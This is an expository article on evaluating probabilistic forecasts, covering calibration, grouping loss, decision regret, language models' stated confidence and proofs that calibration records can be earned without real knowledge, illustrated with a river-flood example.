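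If a user trusts a calibrated forecast $v$, the expected loss from each action is a straight line in $v$, and she chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Her expected loss therefore follows the lowest line at each $v$, which gives a concave curve, one that never bends upwards. For the household, the curve rises as $10v$ until it reaches 4 and then stays flat. Blending forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 into forecasts nearer the middle either raises the average height of a concave curve or leaves it unchanged, so it never reduces the average loss of any user who trusts the forecasts.

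It is enough to check the people deciding whether to buy a barrier. If protection costs a fraction $t$ of the damage, the average loss from trusting a calibrated forecast, as a share of the damage, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(t, p)] = t - \mathbb{E}[\max(t - p, 0)].$$

The last term is what the forecast saves compared with protecting every day. It equals the area under the cumulative distribution of the forecasts from 0 to $t$. According to one of the theorems that DeGroot and Fienberg collect, A is at least as refined as B exactly when this area is at least as large for A at every $t$. So if every possible barrier buyer does at least as well with A, every other user does too, however many actions she has to choose from. The third river forecaster meets this condition against the second, and the second against the first, which is why the costs in the earlier table never rise from left to right.

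### Calibrated forecasters that users rank differently

Many pairs of forecasters fail the test in both directions. Two more forecasters on the same river form such a pair. The *alarm* forecaster recognises some of the dangerous days. She gives 0.9 on 160 type A days and 0.4 on the other 640 days, which include 240 of type A and 400 of type B. The *all-clear* forecaster recognises some of the safe days. He gives 0.1 on 160 type B days and 0.6 on the other 640, which include 400 of type A and 240 of type B. Both are perfectly calibrated. Floods follow on 256 of the 640 days when the alarm forecaster gives 0.4, and on 384 of the 640 days when the all-clear forecaster gives 0.6.

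| Price of protection | Second | Alarm | All-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

The household, which pays 4 for protection, would raise the barrier every day if it followed the alarm forecaster, so her alarms are worth nothing to it. It needs a reason to leave the barrier down, and the all-clear forecaster provides one on 160 days. A neighbour whose barrier costs 6 needs a reason to raise it, because she would do so only when fairly sure of a flood. The all-clear forecaster never gives her a probability above 0.6. If the barrier costs 5, the second forecaster is the best of the three.

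All three forecasters have a Brier score of 0.21 and a grouping loss of 0.12, so a buyer couldn't use either figure to choose between them. Under the logarithmic score, the alarm and all-clear forecasters are slightly better than the second, at 0.87 bits against 0.88. Foster and Hart construct a case in which one of two perfectly calibrated forecasters has the better refinement score under the Brier rule but the worse one under another proper rule. Because every decision problem gives rise to a proper score, when two scores rank forecasters differently, users facing different decisions can be better served by different forecasters.

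A town that can afford both new forecasters doesn't have to choose between them. It knows that the chance of a flood is 0.9 on the alarm forecaster's 160 alarm days, 0.1 on the all-clear forecaster's 160 safe days, and 0.5 on the remaining 480 days. At prices of 4 and 6, acting on these chances costs 3.4 and 4.4 respectively, the same as following the better forecaster at each price. But the town should not simply average the two forecasts, because that would give 0.75 on days when the chance is 0.9, and 0.25 on days when it is 0.1. DeGroot and Fienberg warn that an average of two calibrated forecasts may not be calibrated.

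### Measuring the distance between two forecasters

Blackwell's ordering shows which of two forecasters is more informative, if either is, but not by how much. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) measure the difference with the *informativeness gap* of one forecaster over another. This is the largest advantage in average payoff that the first forecaster offers in any decision problem, when the user trusts whichever forecast she gets. To keep the gap finite, they consider only problems in which the payoff of any one action differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes.

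For calibrated forecasters, the gap is twice the largest difference, over all thresholds $t$, between the two areas in the test above. The largest advantage arises in a choice between two actions, where one is better by 1 if the event happens and the other is better by 1 if it does not. In the river example, the third forecaster has a gap of 0.2 over the second and 0.4 over the first, and the gaps in the other direction are zero. The gap between the alarm and all-clear forecasters is 0.12 in both directions.

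The definition also covers miscalibrated forecasters, which Blackwell's ordering does not. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50 percent chance of rain. A second correctly gives 0 or 100 percent on 99 percent of days. On the remaining days, it gives 49 percent when the frequency of rain is 51 percent, and 51 percent when the frequency is 49 percent. Only the first forecaster is calibrated, but users would do at least as well with the second in every decision problem.

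They then compared forecasts from four language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on ten kinds of event involving rain and the price of Bitcoin. One model rarely dominated the other outright in the 60 pairs, but in more than 80 percent of pairs at least one model was never worse than the other by more than about 0.05 in any decision. On one rain question, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score than Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252) but a slightly worse expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency (0.365 against 0.358). The informativeness gap was 0.215 in Gemini's favour and 0.082 in Qwen's. Gemini is therefore the safer choice for a provider who does not know what users will do with the forecasts, although Qwen was more useful at low thresholds.

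### Correct relative to what is known

Two forecasters can disagree every day even if both match the observed frequencies within each level set. Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts must agree in the long run if both meet a much stricter standard of calibration. Under this standard, the forecasts must also match the frequency on every subsequence of occasions that a computable rule can select in advance from the information taken into account. The first river forecaster fails this standard if that information includes the type of day, because a rule can select all type B days, and floods follow only 10 percent of them.

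Dawid regarded the agreed values as objectively correct probabilities for the sequence, though, in his view, they change with the information the forecasts use. A forecast of 0.5 is correct for someone who knows only how often the river floods. The second forecaster's 0.7 and 0.3 are correct given a reading from an instrument that identifies the type correctly three times in four, and 0.9 and 0.1 are correct given the type itself. Tsyplakov likewise distinguishes a forecast that is calibrated with respect to itself from one that is calibrated with respect to all the available information. Any forecast of the second kind is also of the first kind, but a forecast of the first kind may not be of the second.

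Even the third forecaster's grouping loss depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose the town installs a river gauge, which shows that a flood is certain on 320 of the 400 type A days, impossible on 320 of the 400 type B days, and has a 0.5 chance on the other 160. The third forecaster's 0.9 and 0.1 are still calibrated. But once the gauge reading counts as an input, 0.04 of the 0.09 that was irreducible becomes grouping loss, and the other 0.05 remains irreducible. A household that reads the gauge pays 2.4 a day instead of 2.5.

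## How much does this cost in a given decision, and can it be measured?

How much a user loses depends on the decision as well as on the grouping loss. With the first river forecaster, the same grouping loss costs the household 1.5 a day at one price of protection and nothing at another. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) works out how much regret a given grouping loss can cause in a choice between two actions. It then tests whether someone with only a model and a record of outcomes can estimate that regret.

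### Splitting the regret

Consider three ways of using the same decision threshold $t$. A user can compare $t$ with the forecast as it stands. She can recalibrate first and compare $t$ with the observed frequency $c$ in the forecast's level set. If she somehow knew the true probability of each case, she could use that instead. Her average loss never rises from one method to the next, so her regret against the ideal decision splits into two parts that are never negative:

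$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{\text{loss}(\text{forecast}) - \text{loss}(\text{recalibrated})}_{\text{calibration regret}} + \underbrace{\text{loss}(\text{recalibrated}) - \text{loss}(\text{true})}_{\text{grouping regret}}.$$

Calibration regret is another name for the full version of swap regret. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that researchers often study only calibration regret, which gives no information about grouping regret.

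Both parts grow with the stakes. Let $\Delta$ be the loss added by a false alarm plus the loss added by a miss, which for the household is $4 + 6 = 10$. Taking the wrong action when the event has probability $q$ raises the expected loss by $\Delta\,|q - t|$. For example, raising the barrier on a type B day adds $10 \times |0.1 - 0.4| = 3$ to the expected loss.

The same rule gives the calibration regret in the level set with forecast $v$ and observed frequency $c$:

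$$R_{\text{cal}}(v) = \begin{cases} \Delta\,|c - t| & \text{if } v \text{ and } c \text{ are on opposite sides of } t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A miscalibrated forecast therefore causes no loss if it is on the right side of the threshold, which is why the user with a threshold of 0.5 lost nothing in the earlier example from Hu and Wu. For the neighbour with a threshold of 0.3, the formula gives a loss of $10 \times |0.2 - 0.3| = 1$ on each day with a forecast of 0.4. Averaged over all days, this matches her swap regret of 0.5 a day.

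She could recalibrate the forecasts, or keep them and raise her cut-off to 0.5. Moving the cut-off removes all calibration regret as long as the observed frequency never falls when the forecast rises. It saves her no work, though, because she needs the observed frequencies to choose the new cut-off.

### From grouping loss to grouping regret

Within a level set, the grouping regret comes from the cases whose true probability is on the other side of the threshold from the average:

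$$R_{\text{group}} = \Delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|p^* - t| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{p^* \text{ and } c \text{ on opposite sides of } t\}\,\big].$$

For the first forecaster, these are the type B days, which make up half of all days, so the regret is $10 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.3 = 1.5$.

That calculation uses the true probabilities. Suppose the household knows only their average $c$ in the level set and their variance $g$, which is the grouping loss there. Many different rivers have the same $c$ and $g$, and they do not all cost the household the same. Perez-Lebel and colleagues look for the cheapest and the most expensive, and obtain

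$$\Delta\,\max(0,\; g - V_{\min}) \;\le\; R_{\text{group}} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\Big(\sqrt{g + (c-t)^2} - |c-t|\Big),$$

where $V_{\min}$ is $(1-c)(c-t)$ if $c$ is at or above the threshold and $c\,(t-c)$ if it is below.

The lower bound depends on how much the true probabilities can vary without causing a mistake. The first forecaster's average is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, so the household makes no mistakes if every day has a flood chance between 0.4 and 1. Probabilities in that range with an average of 0.5 have a maximum variance, $V_{\min}$, of $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. The actual variance is 0.16, so some days must have a flood chance below 0.4. For this variance, regret is lowest when 27.5 percent of days have no chance of a flood, 37.5 percent have a 0.4 chance and 35 percent have a certain flood. The household wastes 4 on each of the safe days, and either action is equally good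 on the days at 0.4, so its regret is 1.1. The formula gives the same figure, $10 \times (0.16 - 0.05)$.

Regret is largest when the river has only two kinds of day, one on each side of the threshold, because differences between days on the same side add to the variance without causing wrong decisions. Choosing the split between the two kinds to maximize regret gives the upper bound, which here is $5 \times (\sqrt{0.17} - 0.1)$, or about 1.56. A river that is safe on 39 percent of days and has a 0.82 chance of flooding on the rest comes within a thousandth of this bound. No river can reach it exactly, because that would require some days to have a flood probability slightly below zero. At a threshold of 0.5, a river can reach the bound exactly.

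The household's actual regret is 1.5, near the top of the range from 1.1 to 1.56, because the real river also has only two kinds of day.

### When grouping matters most

The same forecaster, with the same grouping loss of 0.16, gives these figures at other prices of protection:

| Price | Threshold | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
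| 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |

Grouping regret is largest when the calibrated forecast is at the threshold. There $V_{\min}$ is zero, so any variation puts some cases on the wrong side of the threshold, and the regret is between $\Delta g$ and $\tfrac12\Delta\sqrt{g}$. Far from the threshold, a small grouping loss may be harmless. For example, both of the second forecaster's level sets have a grouping loss of 0.12, but at a threshold of 0.4 the regret is 1.25 on days with a forecast of 0.3 and 0.75 on days with a forecast of 0.7.

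Calibration regret, by contrast, is zero when the observed frequency equals the threshold, even if the forecast is miscalibrated, because both actions are then equally good on average. It is large when the frequency is far from the threshold and the forecast is on the wrong side. A user in that position gains most from recalibration, which is easy. A user whose calibrated forecasts cluster around her threshold needs a forecaster who can tell more cases apart.

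### Estimating grouping loss without the true probabilities

A record of forecasts and outcomes gives $c$, but $g$ is the variance of probabilities that nobody observes. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate part of it by dividing each level set into regions according to the inputs and comparing how often the event happens in each region. The variance splits exactly:

$$g = \underbrace{\text{variance between region averages}}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\text{average variance within regions}}_{\text{residual}}.$$

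Calculating the explained part requires only average outcomes. Suppose an analyst doesn't know each day's type but has readings from the instrument that identifies it correctly three times in four. She divides the first forecaster's 800 days by reading and finds that floods occurred on 70 percent of the days in one half and 30 percent in the other. The variance between those averages is 0.04, so the grouping loss is at least 0.04. Dividing the days by type would show the full loss of 0.16, including the 0.12 that comes from differences within the two halves.

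Chance can make this estimate too high. If the analyst assigned the 800 days at random to 40 groups of 20, the flood frequencies would still differ from group to group, and she would find a grouping loss of about 0.012 where her groups explain nothing. The estimator subtracts the variance that chance alone would produce. With $n$ cases in the level set, $n_j$ of them in region $j$, and observed frequencies $\hat c$ and $\hat\mu_j$, the corrected figure is

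$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\hat\mu_j - \hat c)^2 \;-\; \left[\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\hat\mu_j(1-\hat\mu_j)}{n_j - 1} - \frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n-1}\right].$$

Binning also inflates the estimate. A neural network rarely gives the same probability twice, so analysts pool nearby forecasts into perhaps 15 bins. A bin that holds every forecast from 0.5 to 1 mixes cases to which the network gave different probabilities, so some of the variation within the bin is not grouping loss. The estimator therefore fits a smooth curve of observed frequency against forecast and subtracts the variance of that curve within each bin.

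The estimate also depends on the choice of regions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used a decision tree, a program that splits data by a series of yes-or-no questions, to find regions with different outcomes. The tree splits inputs based on the network's internal description of them, taken from its next-to-last layer. They used one half of the data to choose the regions and the other half to measure outcomes, so that chance patterns would not inflate the estimate. In simulations with known true probabilities, the corrected estimate came close to the real grouping loss once the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected one was far too high.

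Even so, the method gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss $g$, because some variation always remains inside the regions. If it finds no grouping loss, the tree may just have used the wrong splits. Underestimating $g$ leaves the lower bound on regret valid but can make the upper bound too low. For the first forecaster, an estimate of 0.04 gives a range for regret from 0 to about 0.62, while the actual regret is 1.5.

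### The first measurements on neural networks

*Beyond Calibration* applied the estimator to 15 image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks are all now several generations old. The main test used 30,000 pictures showing the same kinds of object in other forms, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. The event being forecast was that the network's top answer was correct. A similar test had BART, a language model, classify whether a question belonged to a given topic, for five topics it had been trained on and five it had not.

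| Network and test | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, at least | Grouping loss after recalibration, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, photographs | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, paintings, toys etc. | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, paintings, toys etc. | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
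| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Recalibration brought the calibration loss to 0.000 in all five rows and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. ConvNeXt Tiny and ViT B-16 were nearly equally accurate on the unfamiliar pictures, but ConvNeXt Tiny had less calibration loss and about twice the estimated grouping loss. Someone choosing between them by calibration alone would have picked ConvNeXt Tiny, even though it mixed unlike cases more.

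Substantial grouping loss appeared mainly when the test material differed from the training material. One explanation is that training prepares a network better for some kinds of new material than for others. Sketches were easier than average for these networks, and tattoos and embroidery were harder, but the networks could still assign the same confidence to a sketch and a tattoo.

### A test on hate-speech detection

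In their 2025 paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether estimates of regret are good enough to guide a decision about a model. Their example was hate-speech moderation, where a social network damages its reputation by missing hate speech and loses content and users by removing harmless posts. The network's threshold for removing a post depends on how it weighs these errors. The researchers combined six existing hate-speech classifiers with 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. For each combination, they estimated the regret, then improved the classifier in several ways and measured how much better the decisions became.

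They first compared the estimated calibration regret with the gain from *isotonic regression*, a standard recalibration method that fits a never-decreasing curve from forecasts to observed frequencies. The two figures nearly matched, and the estimate accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the gain ($r^2 = 0.88$). Expected calibration error and three other measures of miscalibration hardly predicted the gain. These measures don't depend on the threshold, so they include errors that never change a decision.

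The harder test was to predict how much further work would add after a classifier had been recalibrated. The researchers tried four methods: retraining the classifier's last layer, correcting its forecasts region by region, and two versions of *stacking*, which trains a new model on the inputs together with the old model's forecast. The estimated grouping regret, taken as the midpoint between the two bounds, had an $r^2$ of about 0.5 with the extra gain across the four methods. The $r^2$ was at most 0.1 for every measure of calibration error, for the Brier score, and for a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases.

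An $r^2$ of 0.5 leaves half the variation unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable, since the same grouping loss can cause different amounts of regret. The actual gains also tended to exceed the estimates, as expected if the regions capture only part of the grouping loss. The sum of the two estimates correlated more strongly with the whole gain from retraining the last layer, with an $r^2$ of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for calibration regret alone.

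These figures come from one kind of task, and the combinations are not independent because three of the 14 datasets are mergers of others. The estimator also searches for regions in the same internal descriptions that the retrained layers and stacked models learn from, so it predicts what those methods can extract from the existing inputs. The model's owner wants to know this, but the estimator may miss what a very different model could find.

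Estimating regret first can save computing time. Isotonic regression was at least ten times faster than the four other recalibration methods and improved decisions more than any of them. Stacking with boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave larger gains but took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest using such methods only when the estimated grouping regret is large enough to justify the extra computation. If the regret is small and the decisions are still not good enough, the forecasts need better inputs, like the town's river gauge.

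### The stated confidence of language models

A language model can also forecast whether its own answer is correct, if the user asks for a probability. This *stated confidence* is prone to grouping loss because the same model answers very different questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

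Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found this pattern in Mistral-7B, a small model of the time. They asked it for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. The confidence was close to calibrated overall, but while calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, it was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. In another test, the model named the composers of songs and stated its confidence directly. Recalibration cut the calibration loss from 0.947 to 0.0004 but barely moved the estimated grouping loss, from 0.096 to 0.091. For LLaMA-7B, with confidence based on agreement, recalibration nearly doubled the estimated grouping loss, from 0.047 to 0.088.

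In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had an expected calibration error between 0.16 and 0.27. Recalibration with isotonic regression reduced this to between 0.005 and 0.032, so much of the error was easy to correct. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100 percent, while the confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. Recalibration can lower confidence that is too high, but it gives a reader little help in telling which answers are more likely to be right when nearly all have the same stated confidence.

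In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, questions they could answer or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and declining scored 0, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models answered too often when the penalty was high. Wang and colleagues then overrode the models' choices by applying the correct threshold to their stated confidence. They divided scores by $1+\lambda$ to make them comparable across penalties. Averaged over penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

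All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Anyone who trusts a calibrated forecast scores at least zero, so the remaining shortfall below zero is calibration regret. Recalibration would remove it without any new knowledge of the questions.

Wang and colleagues also report their own regret measure, whose formula resembles that of calibration regret but uses the model's stated confidence instead of the observed frequency. It therefore measures whether a model acts on its stated confidence, not whether its decisions are good. Qwen3-Next-Think had the lowest regret of the ten models by this measure, 0.025, but its average score was −0.79. GPT-5-mini had a regret of 0.159 and scored considerably better.

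Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that stated confidence is useful, either. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), three frontier Claude models had lower calibration error than Jev, a model built to return probabilities, and Jev had lower error than 16 other language models. That ranking doesn't show how well any of them separates right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured both calibration and this separation in small Qwen2.5 models. They compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, 28 percent of which the models answered correctly.

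| Signal | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement, but also about half the resolution. For a fixed set of questions and inputs, resolution and grouping loss add up to a constant, so stated confidence had about 0.032 more grouping loss than agreement. Its calibration error was low because it stayed near the overall rate of correct answers. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.5 after calibration, so a user who accepts an answer only when it is more likely right than wrong would have rejected every answer.

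## Does a good calibration record show that a forecaster knows anything?

Ghosh and colleagues' small models kept their calibration error low by staying near the overall rate of correct answers. A forecaster can even earn a good calibration record while knowing nothing about the subject, by using past results. So far, the forecast has been a fixed function of the inputs, but a weather forecaster makes one forecast a day, sees what happens, and can use the whole record when choosing the next forecast.

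### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In his 1982 paper, Dawid asked what a *coherent* forecaster should think about their own calibration. A forecaster is coherent if no combination of bets they consider fair is certain to lose them money. Dawid's forecaster begins with a probability distribution over everything that might happen. Each forecast $p_t$ is their probability of rain on day $t$, given all they have learned by the day before.

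A tester picks some of the days and compares the forecasts with the weather. The rule for picking can use anything known by the day before, including the forecast, but not the weather on the day itself. (Otherwise it could pick only dry days.) Let $s_t$ be 1 if the rule picks day $t$ and 0 if it does not, and let $y_t$ be 1 if it rains. Dawid proved that if the rule picks infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that

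$$\frac{\sum_{t \le T} s_t\,(y_t - p_t)}{\sum_{t \le T} s_t} \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty.$$

The forecaster's expected error each day is zero by the definition of $p_t$, whatever has happened before. The forecaster therefore sees the errors as like winnings in a fair game, whose average approaches zero over enough rounds. If the rule picks the days with a forecast close to 0.3, the forecaster must be certain that, in the long run, it will rain on close to 30 percent of them.

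Dawid thought this was bad news for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and for years the maximum is above it on 80 percent of days. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the outcomes were like independent tosses of a fair coin, so they must put the record down to extraordinary luck and carry on as before. Correcting the forecasts would be incoherent, because the forecaster had already taken the earlier results into account when making each one.

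Coherence requires forecasters to give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, but no sensible forecaster is that confident. Dawid also wanted to keep Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that could happen, including miscalibration. He advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities like a computer system's output and to change them when the record turns bad, even though this breaks the rules of coherence.

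Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, accepted the theorem but not the lesson Dawid drew from it. A forecaster with a complete probability distribution has already settled how to respond to every possible record, including a terrible one, so Kadane saw no reason for the forecaster to change course later. He added that no one could write down such a distribution. Dawid's advice is therefore reasonable for actual forecasters, who have not thought through every possible record in advance.

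### Weather that defeats any fixed method

Dawid saw that a coherent forecaster who was calibrated whatever the weather did would avoid the conflict, but he doubted that one existed. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) proved him right with a rule that makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast but never equal it. For example, it rains with probability 0.8 if the forecast is 0.3, and with probability 0.3 if the forecast is 0.7.

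Dawid gave a simpler version, which needs no probabilities, in a comment on Oakes's note. In it, it rains if the forecast is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. If a forecaster starts out thinking that every long-run frequency of rain is equally likely and that the days are otherwise unrelated, they will give rain a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ rainy days out of $n$.

| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
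|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | Rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | Rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | Dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | Rain |

The pattern continues forever. It never rains on a day with a forecast of 0.5, and it always rains on the other days.

The same trick works against any *deterministic* forecaster, one whose method gives a single number after each possible history. The forecast is too high by at least 0.5 on every dry day and too low by more than 0.5 on every rainy day, so the errors cannot average out within either group. Anyone who knows the method can work out the whole sequence of rainy and dry days in advance, without waiting for the forecasts.

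### How often does calibration fail?

Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting method fails on uncountably many sequences, and concluded that failure was as normal as success. Dawid replied that these sequences are rare in one sense, because every coherent forecaster gives a total probability of zero to the sequences on which its own forecasts fail.

Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), used a different measure of rarity, taken from topology. It can be described as a game in which two players take turns adding a block of days to a weather record, each block as long as they like. The first player wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the second wants to prevent it. On each turn, the second player makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, until the average error is at least 0.25 on either the days with forecasts below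 0.5 or the remaining days. The second player can do this again whatever the first player adds, so the average errors never settle at zero. Because the second player can always win, topologists call the set of sequences that the first player wanted *meagre*, or negligible. Belot also showed that a typical sequence, in this sense, leaves every forecasting method that a computer could carry out uncalibrated.

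Belot was arguing against the view that rationality requires coherent probabilities. On that view, a rational forecaster must be certain of succeeding at a task where failure is typical. But "typical" is used in an odd sense here, because sequences with any long-run frequency of rain also count as negligible, even though a fair coin produces one with probability 1. The second player could alternate long wet spells with long dry spells so that the overall frequency of rain never settled down. Belot's result shows that certainty about calibration comes from the forecaster's assumptions and not from logic alone. It doesn't estimate how often real forecasters fail, and he accepts that it poses no special problem for practical statisticians.

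### Randomising the forecast

The weather in the table can be set only after each forecast is known. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature in which the forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random. It proves that such a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on every sequence of outcomes. The paper took seven years to be published, and several journals rejected it because the result "cannot be true", according to Hart (2022) in *Calibrated Forecasts*.

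Hart's proof starts with an easier problem. Suppose a rainmaker controls the weather and the forecaster knows the rainmaker's plan, including any coin tosses it involves, but not how they will land. The forecaster can work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest tenth. Whatever the plan, over enough days the frequency of rain on days with the same forecast will be close to that forecast.

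With a fixed number of days and a fixed list of possible forecasts, each player has a finite number of strategies, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If a player can achieve a certain result against any plan, random or not, when told the plan in advance, that player also has a single random strategy that does at least as well against every plan. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing the rainmaker's plan. Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 0.1.

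This proof shows that the strategy exists but doesn't construct it. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple one. For each possible forecast, the forecaster tracks a *gap*, which is the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number it predicted. Suppose it has rained on 23 of the 50 days with a forecast of 0.4, which predicted 20, so the gap is 3. It has rained on 14 of the 40 days with a forecast of 0.5, which also predicted 20, so the gap is −6. The forecaster now forecasts 0.4 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3.

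Rain would make the gap at 0.4 worse and the gap at 0.5 better, and a dry day would do the reverse. The probabilities balance the two effects. To a first approximation, the sum of the squared gaps grows by twice the gap multiplied by the day's error, $y_t - p_t$. The expected value of that product is

$$\tfrac23 \cdot 3 \cdot 0.6 + \tfrac13 \cdot (-6) \cdot 0.5 = 0.2 \quad \text{if it rains,}$$

$$\tfrac23 \cdot 3 \cdot (-0.4) + \tfrac13 \cdot (-6) \cdot (-0.5) = 0.2 \quad \text{if it stays dry.}$$

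The rainmaker's choice makes no difference. If the forecaster had been certain to say 0.4, rain would have made the product 1.8. The remaining 0.2 comes from the distance between the two forecasts, and it shrinks if the forecaster uses a finer scale. The gap can't be negative at a forecast of 0 or positive at a forecast of 1, so either some forecast has a gap of exactly zero, and the forecaster can use it, or the gap changes sign between two neighbouring forecasts, and the forecaster can use that pair.

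The rainmaker may know the forecaster's method, all past weather and forecasts, and even the probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, but must choose the weather before seeing which of the two forecasts came up. A rainmaker who saw the forecast first could make it rain after 0.4 and keep it dry after 0.5, as in the table. Real weather does not react to forecasts, but the guarantee no longer applies when people react to them, as with the town's relief channel.

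Foster and Hart offer another solution for that case, *continuous calibration*, which pools nearby forecasts instead of treating 0.49 and 0.5 as unrelated. A deterministic forecaster can achieve it even if the rainmaker hears each forecast first. The forecaster in the table passes this weaker test because all the forecasts end up close to 0.5 and it rains on half the days.

### Passing the test without any knowledge

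The forecaster with the gaps never looks at a barometer or a calendar. Foster and Hart say "backcasting" would be a better name for the method, since it only repairs the past record. Yet in a calibration test, this forecaster looks just like someone who knows the true chance of rain every day.

If the type of day is random, a forecast based only on past floods can be calibrated only if it stays close to 0.5, so the household by the river would pay about 4 a day, as it does with the first forecaster.

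Good calibration records are therefore weak evidence of skill. The news site FiveThirtyEight reported in 2019 that events it gave a 10 percent chance happened 9 percent of the time, over 107,962 forecasts. Foster and Hart do not suggest that its staff were balancing gaps, but they say good calibration is unsurprising because it is so easy to achieve. A bad record is more revealing. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' ten-year forecasts. Optimists gave their optimistic scenarios a probability of 65 percent, but only 15 percent came true. Pessimists gave their gloomy scenarios 70 percent, and 12 percent came true.

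### Checking calibration on selected days

One response is to make the test harder. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and two rainy days, and a forecaster always says 0.5. The forecasts are calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately. But a tester who checks only the days that follow two dry days will find that it rained on all of them, so the forecasts fail. Dawid's stricter 1985 standard of calibration relies on checks like this.

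Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster who starts with no knowledge can, by randomising, pass any countable collection of such rules, including the collection of every rule that a computer could apply to past weather. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) goes beyond calibration. It shows that if a sceptic bets against the forecasts using a strategy announced in advance, the forecaster can almost surely stop the sceptic from becoming infinitely rich.

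Passing stricter tests does take more than repairing a few averages, though. In the four-day cycle, a forecaster can pass the check on days that follow two dry ones only by learning to give rain a probability near 1 on those days. The forecaster starts out ignorant but has to pick up any pattern that the rules can detect, and those forecasts would be useful to a household. (Checking groups of inputs instead of groups of days leads to multicalibration.)

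Sandroni also proved a more general result, which Foster and Vohra describe in their 2011 review. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days and, at least 95 percent of the time, passes anyone who knows the true probabilities. Then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the weather turns out to be. The proof uses the minimax theorem again. For example, a one-day test has to pass almost everyone to avoid failing a forecaster who knows the true probability.

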